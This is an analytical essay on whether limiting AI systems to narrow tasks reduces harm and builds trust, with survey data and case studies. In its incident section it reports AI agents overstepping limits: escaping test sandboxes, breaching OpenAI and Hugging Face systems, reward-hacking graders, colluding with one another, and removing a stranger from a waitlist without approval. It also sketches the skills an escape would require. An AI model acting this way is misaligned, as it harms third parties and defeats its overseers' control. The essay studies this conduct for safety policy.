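The risk appears to be small for an organisation that fine-tunes a model on good examples. But real records contain errors, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that the amount of misalignment depended on how much of the data was wrong. A standard test on held-out cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because it covers only the intended task. The organisation would also have to test the model on unrelated requests, which makes a narrow tool less convenient. If the product can return only a label, a general change in behaviour has few ways to show, though the labels could still get worse.

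### Cost, strength and reversibility

| Route | Cost | How well it limits the system | How easily someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one task | New data and engineering for every task; impractical if the skill depends on many others | Very well, since other abilities never develop | Only by retraining |
| Pruning | Low for anyone who has a general model | Uncertain; skills overlap, and nobody has shown that pruned language models lose the others | Partly, in some small networks, with brief training |
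| Unlearning | Low | Suppresses one named ability | Easily, with brief training |
| Unlearning, then distillation | High; the noise variant needs 60% to 80% of the computation for retraining | Removes one named ability, mostly shown in small models | With much more training |
| Filtering the data | Under 1% extra computation in *Deep Ignorance*, but only for a model not yet trained | Removes knowledge of one subject, but not the ability to use information supplied later | With much more training, or by supplying the information |
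| Training to refuse | Low | Unevenly; the abilities remain | Easily, for anyone who can retrain the model |
| Wrapper | Lowest | Very well for a fixed list of answers, poorly for free text | Immediately, for whoever runs it |

Most organisations can use only some of these routes. A council can commission a classifier or put a wrapper around a commercial model, but it can't filter the data that another company has already used to train a model. It has to rely on the developer for that, and a developer with thousands of customers has little reason to remove a subject that any of them might want.

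The last column also matters much more for some models than for others. When a company keeps a model on its own computers, outsiders can't retrain it unless the company lets them, so even a weak limit may hold against them. The company can still lift the limit at any time, and a customer may not find out. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. For those models, the only limits likely to last are those the developer built in before release, and experiments so far measure how long they last in tokens of extra training, not in years.

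## Does a limited scope reduce harm?

Limiting an AI system's scope reduces harm only if its breadth contributes to the danger, so each kind of harm has to be considered separately. A limit might prevent one of these harms without affecting the others: an agent breaking out of its test environment, a criminal designing a poison, a risk score being wrong about a defendant, or a doctor who relies on AI no longer looking carefully.

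### Why escaping control takes many skills

An AI system would need several different skills to act against its operators for long. It would have to get past technical controls, obtain money or computing power, avoid notice, adapt when people responded, and probably deceive someone. A protein-folding program can do none of this. A program that could only break into computers might get past the technical controls but fail at the rest.

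As an invented example, suppose a lasting escape takes five steps and a general system has a 90% chance of success at each. Its chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If a narrower system has the same 90% chance at four of them but only a 1% chance at the fifth, its overall chance is 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.7%.

The calculation assumes that the system can't get around the weak step. But the system might find a plan that doesn't need the missing skill, or a person or another program might supply that skill. A narrow scope therefore protects best when the system lacks several of the necessary skills and works alone.

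### Agents that overstepped their limits in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software, using isolated environments without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models got out, communicated through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

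The agents were mainly looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI attributes the agents' persistence partly to the very large amount of reasoning they did and to their preoccupation with how the test would be graded. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded complex cheating, which may have made the main model more likely to use similar methods in the test.

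The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. A later search found a fourth. In each case the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Another published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

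Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models themselves, but it has since changed its view. In a fuller assessment, it found that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

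Other incidents began with requests that had nothing to do with hacking. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked an AI assistant to book a sold-out gym class. The assistant booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it removed a stranger from the list. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), noted that he hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the assistant couldn't undo it.

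OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially blocked it. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December.

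### Whether scope, autonomy or access was to blame

Investigators need detailed records to establish why an agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Most public evidence on these incidents comes from the companies themselves, so the judgements in this table are tentative.

| Incident | Would a narrower system have prevented it? | Would human approval of each action? | Would tighter access? |
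|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests | Not reliably, since hacking was the task | Probably | Only if the barrier had been stronger |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Not reliably, for the same reason | Probably | Yes, in Anthropic's view |
| Gym booking | Yes, if it could only fill in the normal booking form | Yes, if the man had understood what he was approving | Yes, if the gym's software had enforced its own rules |
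| Hospital data | Yes, if it could only fetch approved files | Probably | Yes |

The immediate problem in Anthropic's tests was access, and autonomy allowed that access to cause damage. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person approving the steps. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The institute hadn't told the agents how they could use that access, which it considers a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI.

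The gym and hospital cases are better evidence for narrowness. Neither job required the ability to get round another organisation's controls, and a purpose-built booking tool would not have had it. Capability minimisation would remove this kind of spare capability.

Scope also affects how well the other limits work. OpenAI had restricted its agents' access, but the agents were skilled enough to break through. A breast-screening program that returns a score cannot give itself internet access, even if the hospital's network is badly configured. Least privilege is therefore more dependable for a narrow system than for a general one that can find flaws in the software enforcing it.

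Narrow systems do cheat. OpenAI describes a game-playing agent that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. This harmed nobody because the agent could affect only the game. A general agent that learns to cheat at one task can cheat at others too. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, which Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research considers more worrying.

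Companies can reduce the danger without narrowing their models. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI had been running its monitoring system on the tests in which the models breached Hugging Face, the system would also have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic built a simulation in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models misbehaved in such tests about 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still far too often to rely on the models' restraint alone.

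These incidents are only partial evidence about loss of control in Aguirre's sense. No agent gained lasting independence, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But the incidents do show that general agents can already combine several of the skills an escape needs, and that a company may take weeks to notice. An OpenAI team first saw the unauthorised communication in late May, nearly two months before the company understood its significance.

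### Narrow systems that made serious mistakes

Error and discrimination depend much less on how broad a system is. Relins and Birks want police to prefer narrow tools, but they concede in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the record in criminal justice shows such tools aren't guaranteed to be safe.

COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

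The company replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants whom COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures are correct. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) showed that they are connected by a formula:

share wrongly flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Suppose a tool has *v* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.3 for each of two groups. In the first group, where half reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 47% of the people who don't reoffend. In the second, where 40% reoffend, it wrongly flags 31% of them.

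The same arithmetic would apply to a general model that sorted the same people into the same two categories, so narrowness neither causes nor prevents this unfairness. In practice, *p* measures recorded reoffending, which depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

COMPAS wasn't especially accurate either. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that it was right about 65% of the time. Groups of people recruited online, who read only a short description of each defendant, were right 67% of the time, and a simple formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions did equally well.

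Face analysis has a similar record. Timnit Gebru, who argues for well-scoped tools, has also studied how they fail. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms that match one face to another. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although some of the most accurate showed little difference. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security footage.

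The fixed task did help people find and correct some of these faults. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test and found that the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. This supports the argument that narrow systems are easier to test. But the companies made those improvements after outsiders embarrassed them, and a court that relied on COMPAS faced no comparable pressure to stop using it.

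Relins and Birks also argue that narrow tools are so slow and expensive to build that few reach use, which gives regulators a chance to keep up. The slow pace limits how many tools can go wrong, but not how many people each one affects, since many courts can buy the same score. The advantage is also shrinking. If a general model can label the training data, as one did for the council's cheaper classifier, organisations can build narrow tools much faster than regulators can inspect them.

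### Misuse within one subject

Narrow scope prevents a great deal of casual misuse, but it offers no protection if the system's one subject is dangerous.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes how Fabio Urbina and colleagues used their small pharmaceutical company's software to look for toxic compounds instead of medicines. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, so they didn't test the predictions, and producing such a compound would still have required materials and expertise. But the demonstration showed that a narrow system can be dangerous while doing almost the same job it was built for.

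Specialised biological models raise the same concern. In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy research organisations, assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They placed 13 in the category that most urgently needed action, and 8 of those were fully open for anyone to download. In the same year, the research group Epoch AI found that only about 3% of some 370 biological models had any safeguards.

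General models create a different risk because they can explain things to people without training. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A specialised tool is more useful to someone who already knows the field. Keeping general models away from this subject would reduce the risk from novices, and restricting access to the most hazardous specialised tools would reduce the risk from experts. A rule that simply favoured narrow systems would not restrict those tools.

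### Losing skills to a narrow tool

People can depend too much on software that does only one thing. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. Relying on this very narrow tool may have weakened the doctors' skills, but the study was not a randomised trial, so differences between patients or in doctors' workloads may explain part of the fall.

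People can come to depend on a general AI system for more of their work than on a narrow one. A doctor who relies on polyp-detecting software still has to talk to patients and choose treatments without it, whereas a general assistant can take over part of every task. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre also warns that companies will use AI helpers, in place of search engines and social media feeds, to persuade people and make money from them. A company that supplies someone's news, shopping advice and emotional support has more opportunities to do this than the maker of a translation program.

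Narrow tools can still be designed to capture attention, as social media feeds are, so limiting a system's scope would reduce the range of its influence on users more than the strength of that influence.

### When limited tools work together

The comparisons so far treat each system separately, but organisations connect their software. Suppose the council links three limited tools to handle repairs (the figures are invented). A classifier labels each tenant's message. A booking program calls out a contractor from an approved list whenever the label is "emergency". A payment program pays that contractor £150.

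The classifier wrongly labels 2% of routine requests as emergencies. When a clerk read every flagged message, each mistake wasted about a minute. Once the tools are connected, 39,000 routine requests a year lead to 780 unnecessary call-outs, which cost £117,000. The classifier is as accurate as before and the other two programs work perfectly, so testing each tool separately would not have revealed this cost.

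This chain has more autonomy and access than any of its parts, but it still only arranges repairs. Its scope changes if the council replaces the fixed links with a general model that can call the tools in any order. Suppose the council also adds programs that search tenancy records, draft letters and send them. Six tools and up to three steps allow 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sequences. Most are useless, but searching, drafting and sending would let the system write to tenants about their debts, which nobody built or tested it to do.

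Drexler and Aguirre both see combining AI components as a way to get broad ability safely. In Aguirre's version, engineers join the components to ordinary software so that people can monitor how the parts work together. Keep The Future Human describes a system that is highly general and highly capable as a whole, though no single component comes close to that. Aguirre expects people to be able to control the system strictly.

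Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are alarmed by the same possibility. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report. It sends a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

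Such a system could form on a larger scale without anyone planning it. Tomašev and colleagues expect customers to choose cheap specialised agents over expensive general ones, and shared technical standards already help agents find and use one another. A better coordinating program could then combine many existing skills quite suddenly. Because there might be no clear moment when general ability arrives, they suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no single member could, across many kinds of work. People might even become narrow components themselves, doing physical or expert tasks for a network that sets its own objectives.

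The paper presents an argument without testing it experimentally, and its agents are limited only in that they lack the full range of human abilities. All four agents in the financial example could be the same language model with different tools. It is much less clear that systems as narrow as Transpara and AlphaFold would combine into something general without a general model to coordinate them.

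OpenAI's July incident is the closest real case, though its agents were general too. OpenAI reports that the agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries and computing power than any one of them might have alone. Some looked for weaknesses while others searched for passwords or coordinated the work. They also got in one another's way, and a few refused to take part. One agent hesitated over an action it had recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Testing the first agent alone could have shown its hesitation but not that it would go ahead once another agent approved.

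*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes this as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the whole system. The size of the gap depends mainly on who controls the connections between agents. If engineers set them in ordinary code, as in the council's first chain, they can test the whole chain, cap its spending and put the clerk back. Drexler's and Aguirre's hopes are reasonable for systems of that kind, but much less so for the open networks that worry Tomašev and colleagues, in which agents choose their own partners.

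Tomašev and colleagues would keep markets of agents separate from the open internet and have people check outputs before they affect the real world. They advise against relying on any single measure, and would add safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. The failure of isolation at OpenAI is a reason to take that advice seriously.

### Which harms narrowness reduces and which it moves

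The case for narrow AI is strongest when the risk is loss of control, provided that the system is truly narrow and nobody connects it to a general one. A purpose-built tool also prevents accidents like the gym booking, in which an agent uses an ability its job doesn't require. For general agents that people will use anyway, isolation, monitoring and human approval would probably prevent more harm than telling them to stick to one task.

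Limiting a system's scope does not remove the risks of discrimination or dangerous specialised knowledge. A court gains little by replacing a general model with an unfair scoring tool, except that someone can measure the unfairness and challenge it. The risk from a hazardous biological model depends on who can use it and whether suppliers check orders for the materials.

Limiting the scope of AI systems shifts some harm without reducing it. Criminals can still find a general model elsewhere. A council that replaces one general assistant with a dozen narrow tools may transfer risk from the tools to the connections between them, where no supplier is clearly responsible. If a law limited the breadth of each product but ignored combinations, a company could comply by selling the parts separately and leaving customers to assemble them.

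## Do narrow deployments build trust and public understanding?

Some advocates of narrow AI hope that people will come to trust and understand AI if they first meet it in limited, well-tested tools. This hope covers three separate outcomes. For example, a council might use an AI tool to handle tenants' repair requests. Tenants accept the tool if they are willing to let the council use it. Their trust is calibrated if they rely on the tool for requests it handles well and ring the office about those it handles badly. They understand it if they know what it can do and that this reveals little about a chatbot or a face-recognition camera.

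A tenant may use the tool every month only because the council has closed its phone line. Another may like it so much that she never checks whether it has recorded her report of a gas smell. Both tenants accept the tool, but neither case shows that people who accept a tool also use good judgement about it.

### Which uses people accept

In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents about eight uses of AI. They drew the sample from a panel recruited at random and weighted it to match the population. People rated how beneficial each use would be and, separately, how much it concerned them. The table shows seven of the uses, with figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025).

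| Use | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Most often chosen benefit | Stronger on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | Speed (89%) | Benefit |
| Estimating cancer risk from a scan | Under 50% | 86% | Earlier detection (85%) | Benefit |
| General-purpose language models | 61% | 63% | Automating tasks (56%) | Benefit |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | Faster support (48%) | Concern |
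| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | Speed and ease (52%) | Concern |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | Easier travel for people who have difficulty driving (63%) | Concern |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | Faster support (50%) | Concern |

General-purpose language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, were the only broad systems on the list. More people thought them beneficial than thought the same of four of the narrow uses, although they should have come last if narrowness itself won people over. Mental health chatbots did much worse than the general-purpose models, which is especially hard to explain if people prefer narrow systems. But respondents may have been reacting to the sensitivity of mental health, or to the researchers' description of these chatbots as products that private companies usually develop, and not to the chatbots' scope.

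Familiarity doesn't explain the ranking either. Almost everyone had heard of driverless cars, yet 75% were concerned about them, the highest figure for any use. High stakes don't put people off by themselves, since the two top-ranked uses can ruin a life through a missed cancer or a false match. The most popular uses each had one obvious benefit that most respondents recognised. This explanation is partly circular, because anyone who thinks a tool is beneficial will probably pick a benefit from a list. People were also wary of AI that might replace human company, with 82% worried about this for robotic carers and 68% for mental health chatbots.

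In one comparison from the survey, 67% of respondents had used a general language model to search for answers and recommendations, or were open to doing so, but only 53% had used one for job applications or were open to it. The model is equally broad in both cases, so its breadth can't explain the difference.

American results follow a similar pattern. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,023 adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. Most would give AI some role in forecasting the weather (74%), detecting financial crime (70%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). But 73% wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God, and about two-thirds wanted it to have none in judging whether two people could fall in love,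 even though that task is as narrow as weather forecasting.

An earlier British survey came closer to separating the influences on people's views. Researchers showed people pairs of possible AI applications, each with stated risks and benefits, and asked them to choose. According to the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the application itself generally influenced the choice more than its stated risks or benefits. People favoured some narrow uses (detecting cancer and finding people who needed financial support) and disliked others (marking homework and assessing loan applicants).

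The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, draws a different lesson from some of the same research. It reports that people feel more positive about "well-defined AI use cases with tangible benefits". The surveys provide much better evidence that tangible benefits matter than that a well-defined use does. Assessing eligibility for welfare is a fairly well-defined use, yet more people were concerned about it (59%) than about general language models (47%).

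### What people ask for instead of narrowness

Many people will accept AI in a serious decision only if a person stays in charge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% thought AI should have no part in it.

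These answers concern autonomy more than scope. A program that only decides parole cases is very narrow, yet few people would let it decide alone. When the Ada Lovelace Institute and its partner asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulation, 65% a way to appeal against AI decisions and 61% information about how the system reached a decision. Narrow tools may make appeals and explanations easier to provide, because a reviewer knows what a right answer looks like. Narrowness could then raise acceptance indirectly, but only if the organisation sets up the appeals.

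Some people also have good reasons to differ from the national average. In the UK survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. The extra concern may be justified, given the false matches that NIST found. A campaign that raised everyone's trust to the average would make some people's trust less accurate. Views of face recognition and of AI in welfare assessments also vary with political outlook, according to Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025).

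People keep adopting general chatbots. In February 2026, 42% of US adults used them to search for information and 20% to get medical advice, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). A later report from the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% used them for at least one of eight health purposes. The questions differed, so the two health figures don't show an increase, but they show that many people will take personal, high-stakes questions to systems that weren't built for that purpose.

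### Polls about superintelligence

Campaigners cite polls as evidence that the public wants limited AI tools rather than superintelligence. The best-known poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence and so has an interest in the result. The institute commissioned Bryson Gillette to survey 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% thought developers should never build superhuman AI or should build it only after proving it safe and controllable, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

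Most respondents had probably never considered the question in such detail, so the interviewers supplied a description. It defined superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It also stated that many researchers expected the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks, which could alarm people. But the description mentioned "enormous benefits" too, and respondents rated reasons for development as well as reasons against it.

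The 64% combines 30% who said "never" with 34% who would go ahead once someone had shown the technology was safe, so the second group doesn't oppose general AI in itself. Respondents could also back more than one policy. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so many people must have supported both. The central question was about when, if ever, to build superhuman AI, so an answer of "only when it's safe" doesn't show whether the respondent thinks narrow tools would be a good substitute in the meantime.

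Poll answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll of 1,007 likely US voters in which most questions forced a choice between two options. Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban by 66% to 21%. Asked about a local data centre, 57% chose a ban when the only alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative included safeguards. This sponsor also has a position. *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's purpose as educating people about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence.

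Another poll of about the same size, reported in Sharing4Good's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), found 69% in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe. Supporters published the poll alongside a declaration calling for strict limits on AI. The polls above show that Americans are cautious, but the campaigners need to show more than that. A fairer test of Aguirre's programme would ask people to choose between a world of capable but limited tools, where some cures might arrive later, and a world with superintelligence under strict regulation.

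### Knowing when to overrule a system

High trust is helpful only if people withhold it from wrong answers. Suppose a specialist assistant and a general assistant each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Accepting a right answer saves £4 of staff time, and accepting a wrong one costs £16. (The figures are invented.)

| | Specialist assistant | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users accept (out of 80) | 76 | 68 |
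| Wrong answers that users accept (out of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Total answers accepted | 90 | 76 |
| Net saving | £80 | £144 |

A survey would probably find that people trusted the specialist more. The general assistant would still be worth more to its users, because its users are better at noticing when it is wrong.

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to notice when an AI is wrong. Online workers played a game set on a factory line. An AI called Marvin judged whether each object was defective, and the worker either accepted its answer or pressed a button to get the correct one. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.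 They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could do well only by working out when Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and learned to overrule Marvin on those. She then lost more money on small blue circles, learned to overrule Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a small red one before she realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds and very few afterwards.

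Workers earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors than when there were two, such as "red squares, and also small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more features. Random errors were the most harmful. Workers kept improving when Marvin failed only within the pattern, even if it didn't fail there every time. When it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the pattern, the share of workers who chose well stayed close to half.

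The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's answer earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a cautious worker lost little by ignoring it. Each version had just 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the remaining players probably look like quicker learners than the average person.

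Marvin did one job in every version of the game, so findings like these don't show that narrowness itself helped, though people sometimes take them as support for narrow AI. Workers could sometimes learn Marvin's limits and sometimes couldn't, and a simple, reliable pattern of errors helped them. A narrow tool gives its users a good chance to find such a pattern, since they see the same kind of case repeatedly. But a neural network that reads breast scans may fail on images that look ordinary to a radiologist. The radiologist may also wait months or years to learn that a scan contained a cancer, whereas Marvin's users found out at once.

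A supplier's update can also make what users have learned about a system out of date. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier experiment in which people performed worse with a more accurate version of an AI, because it failed on cases where they had come to rely on it. A council that owns its classifier can decide when to update it and tell staff what has changed, while one that rents a general model may have less control over the timing.

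Organisations can tell people about an AI's errors instead of leaving them to discover the errors themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments in which people received short descriptions of how an AI performed on particular kinds of case. The descriptions could improve people's joint performance with the AI, depending on how obvious its failures already were and whether people could correct them. They had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, so a trust survey alone would not have shown the benefit.

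Researchers still have a lot to learn about which errors people can anticipate. The conference paper *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had compared patterns of AI error.

### Judging a general model from a few answers

With a general model, people also have to decide which jobs to give it. Nobody can try every job, so people generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses two example models to show how this can go wrong. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally easier.

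A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. A user who sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem may assume it can do all mathematics. If that user asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the model gets a third of them wrong. The second model can answer everything the first can and more, but its user receives more wrong answers. This is probably the clearest argument that a narrow system could be easier to trust correctly.

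To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each participant how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tests of subjects such as law, chemistry and logic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Seeing a wrong answer was more likely to change it than seeing a right one.

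Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these changes and used it as a stand-in for people when they assessed eight language models. A person who estimates the probability that the model will be right as *b* scores *b* when it is right and α × (1 − *b*) when it is wrong. They then divided the total by the highest possible score. A larger α gives more weight to mistakes. With α = 1, a sensible person would use the model whenever its chance of being right was above 50%, but with α = 99 they would want to be 99% sure.

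| Model | Score when 50% confidence is enough | Score when the user needs 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. Llama-2, for instance, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then failed a basic arithmetic question that people expected it to get right.

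The differences in the second column are tiny. With α at 99, nearly all of the score comes from how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. By that measure, they would have given both Alpaca and GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, which is badly overconfident. The calculation adjusts for how many mistakes each model makes, and GPT-4 made fewer, so the scores don't show that GPT-4 would cause more harm in total.

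All eight models were general, so the study compared large models with small ones and gives no direct evidence about specialist models. The models are also long out of date, and current ones answer most questions of this kind correctly. People made their estimates after seeing only one example, whereas someone who uses a chatbot daily sees thousands of answers. Vafa and colleagues expected people's judgements to change with experience and recommended repeating the survey over time.

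The reasoning behind the calculus example should still hold as models change. A general model's abilities don't come in the order that a human's do, so success at a hard task is a poor guide to success at an easier one. A repairs tool that returns only a label doesn't lead people to assume that skill at one task implies skill at another, because nobody can ask it for anything else. A tool that chats fluently might, even if a wrapper restricts it to repairs, because tenants may take its fluency as evidence that it knows the building.

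### What the public learns from narrow tools

People can't learn from a tool they have never noticed. In the UK survey, only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% of AI that assesses loan applicants. Awareness of these tools had hardly changed since the previous survey in 2022–23, even though more organisations had begun to use AI in public services. Far more people knew about ChatGPT and about driverless cars, which were not yet part of everyday life in Britain. Most people's knowledge of AI evidently came from news coverage and a general chatbot, with very little from the narrow systems already assessing them.

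Using AI doesn't guarantee understanding it either. The Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked people when AI would be able to do each of 16 things, including some it could already do. They rated 24% as having high knowledge, 61% moderate and 15% low. Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate text, but just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive humans. All three groups used AI about as often as adults in general, though more of the low group (29%) had never tried it.

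That is weak evidence that experience teaches people much about AI's capabilities. The quiz is also not neutral, because the sponsor decided which answers were correct and some items, such as whether AI can act to prevent its own shutdown, are close to the warnings the institute issues. High scorers were more worried about AI's risks, which may partly reflect the choice of questions.

Public understanding of AI is hard to measure, partly because people use the word "AI" to mean different things. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by secondraven, describes a small study that found this by repeating an existing poll with 500 US adults and then interviewing them about their answers. These differences may help explain why one major poll found Americans evenly split on products and services that use AI, while another found far more people concerned than excited about AI in daily life. If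 people mainly encountered AI as separate, named tools, they might find it easier to say which one worried them.

### Whether trust carries over to AI in general

Americans' view of AI hasn't improved as more of them have used it, as we would expect it to if good experiences with AI spread to people's view of the whole technology. The share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in the summer of 2024 to about half in early 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*. But the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 40% expect AI to make society worse.

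British figures are similar. The Tony Blair Institute notes that even people with good personal experiences of AI remain worried about its effect on society. Researchers at King's College London found that members of Generation Z use AI more regularly than Millennials or Baby Boomers, but think it has more risks than benefits and are more likely to limit their own use.

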